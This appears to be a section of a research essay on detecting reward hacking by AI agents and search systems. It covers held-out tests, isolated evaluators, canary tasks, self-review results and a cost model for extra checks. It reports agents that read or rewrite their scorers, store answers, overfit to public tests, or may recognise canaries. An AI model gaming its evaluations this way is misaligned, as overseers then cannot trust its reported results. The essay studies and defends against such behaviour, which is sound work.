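The simplest extra check is to give the winning output a new test. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises AlphaEvolve customers to validate winning programs on held-out data after the search. It also recommends hiding the scoring code from the model, running each program twice to see whether the output changes, and checking the running time, since a program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer.

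A held-out check should cover kinds of input that the original tests left out. In SpecBench, the supervised C compiler's main weakness was handling invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues included 61 of these, such as one that passes three arguments to a two-argument function. A thousand more valid programs would hardly have revealed the weakness, because the compiler already passed over 97% of the held-out tests that combined features in valid programs.

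A check also stops being held out once its results guide the search. Suppose it wrongly accepts 10% of exploits. A developer who keeps submitting different exploits until one passes has an 88% chance of success within twenty attempts. Using fresh tests for each submission avoids this.

The agents in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) can read the scorer in their workspace, and in some tasks they can edit it. A separate evaluator in an isolated container then recalculates the result on data the agents can't see. Comparing the two scores shows whether an improvement is real, even if an agent has rewritten the scorer in its workspace.

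Overseers can also add canary tasks, which no honest solver can pass. In Vaid's programming problems, for example, one of the tests expected a wrong answer. Passing a canary is evidence of exploitation, even without further review of the code. If an agent fails all 60 of 60 canaries, its exploit rate on such tasks is probably below 5%. But canaries test the agent, not the output that the overseer has to judge. They may overestimate the exploit rate on ordinary tasks, where honest work can succeed, or underestimate it if the agent recognizes the canaries.

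An overseer could also check when the score jumps. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, some agents reviewed their own work during the search, a step called retrospection. The model was given the history of its changes and scores and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it concluded that it was, the program added a warning to later prompts. Reviews occurred after each step with a fixed probability, or whenever the score beat the previous best. The table shows the share of cases that counted as reward hacking.

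| When reviews occurred | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviews lowered the rate by 17 to 19 points in two KernelBench settings and didn't help in the other two. Reviewing 15% of steps worked but reviewing 10% or 20% didn't, which is hard to explain, so a developer shouldn't rely on that setting. On ALE-Bench, reviews after each new best score raised the rate by about 21 points. A model may not recognize overfitting to the public cases as cheating when it reads its own code.

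These reviews left the evaluator unchanged and relied on the model that had produced the work. An overseer could instead use the same trigger to run an independent test. When candidates are independent, new best scores become rare as the search goes on, with about five in the first hundred candidates and between seven and eight in the first thousand. Testing every new best would therefore take little effort. If the final winner turned out to be an exploit, the overseer could return to an earlier best that had passed the test.

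### When does an extra check pay?

The answer depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the output is an exploit
- L, the loss from accepting an exploit
- C, the cost of the check
- d, the share of exploits that the check catches
- f, the share of good outputs that it wrongly rejects
- F, the loss from rejecting a good output

The check pays if the losses it prevents exceed its own costs:

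p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × f × F

This is true once p exceeds (C + f × F)/(d × L + f × F).

Suppose a check costs $20 and rejecting a good output costs $500. The check has the error rates of the GPT-5 judge on EvilGenie, which caught 83% of exploits and wrongly flagged 1% of clean submissions. Suppose also that the base policy writes an exploit once in 10,000 attempts and that exploits always get the top score, so the rare-flaw formula gives p for each search length.

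| Loss from a missed exploit | Chance of an exploit at which checking pays | Candidates at which checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 14.6% | About 1,600 |
| $2,000 | 1.5% | About 150 |
| $20,000 | 0.15% | About 15 |
| $200,000 | 0.015% | 2 |

When a task is low-stakes and reversible, the overseer can let outputs from moderately long searches pass without a check. When a mistake would do serious harm, almost any search justifies a check, and its exact length hardly matters. Length matters most between these extremes. If the exploit rate doesn't rise with search, as when agents copy a cheat immediately, the number of candidates is irrelevant to the decision.

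### Does flagging search penalize difficult work?

Hard problems often need long searches, as the factoring of RSA-896 did. Search can also produce better-behaved systems, such as the later agents in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Rejecting outputs because they took long searches would discourage the work in which AI is most useful and reward developers who stop at a mediocre result.

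The usual reply is that overseers can examine flagged outputs more closely instead of rejecting them outright. We can estimate how much this helps using the illustrative length alarm, which caught 69% of hacked runs and wrongly flagged 36% of clean ones. Suppose there are 1,000 outputs, 50 of them exploits, and that each accepted exploit loses $2,000 and each rejected good output loses $500. The table compares five policies with accepting everything, using the same judge as before and assuming that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to search length.

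| Policy | Net gain if a check costs $20 | Net gain if a check costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | $0 | $0 |
| Reject every flagged output | −$102,000 | −$102,000 |
| Check the same number of outputs, picked at random | $22,000 | −$8,000 |
| Check only flagged outputs | $48,000 | $18,000 |
| Check everything | $58,000 | −$22,000 |

Rejecting flagged outputs is by far the worst policy, because it throws away 342 good outputs to stop 34 or 35 exploits. The flag is valuable for choosing which outputs to check when checking takes a lot of work. When checking is easy, as it is for RSA factors, the overseer does better to check everything and ignore how long the search was.

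Checking still delays the outputs of developers who search heavily, and even a good check will reject some of those outputs by mistake. An overseer can weaken the incentive to hide searches by treating outputs without a reliable log as if they came from long searches. The overseer can also pay for the checks and let developers appeal a rejection with new evidence that the output works.
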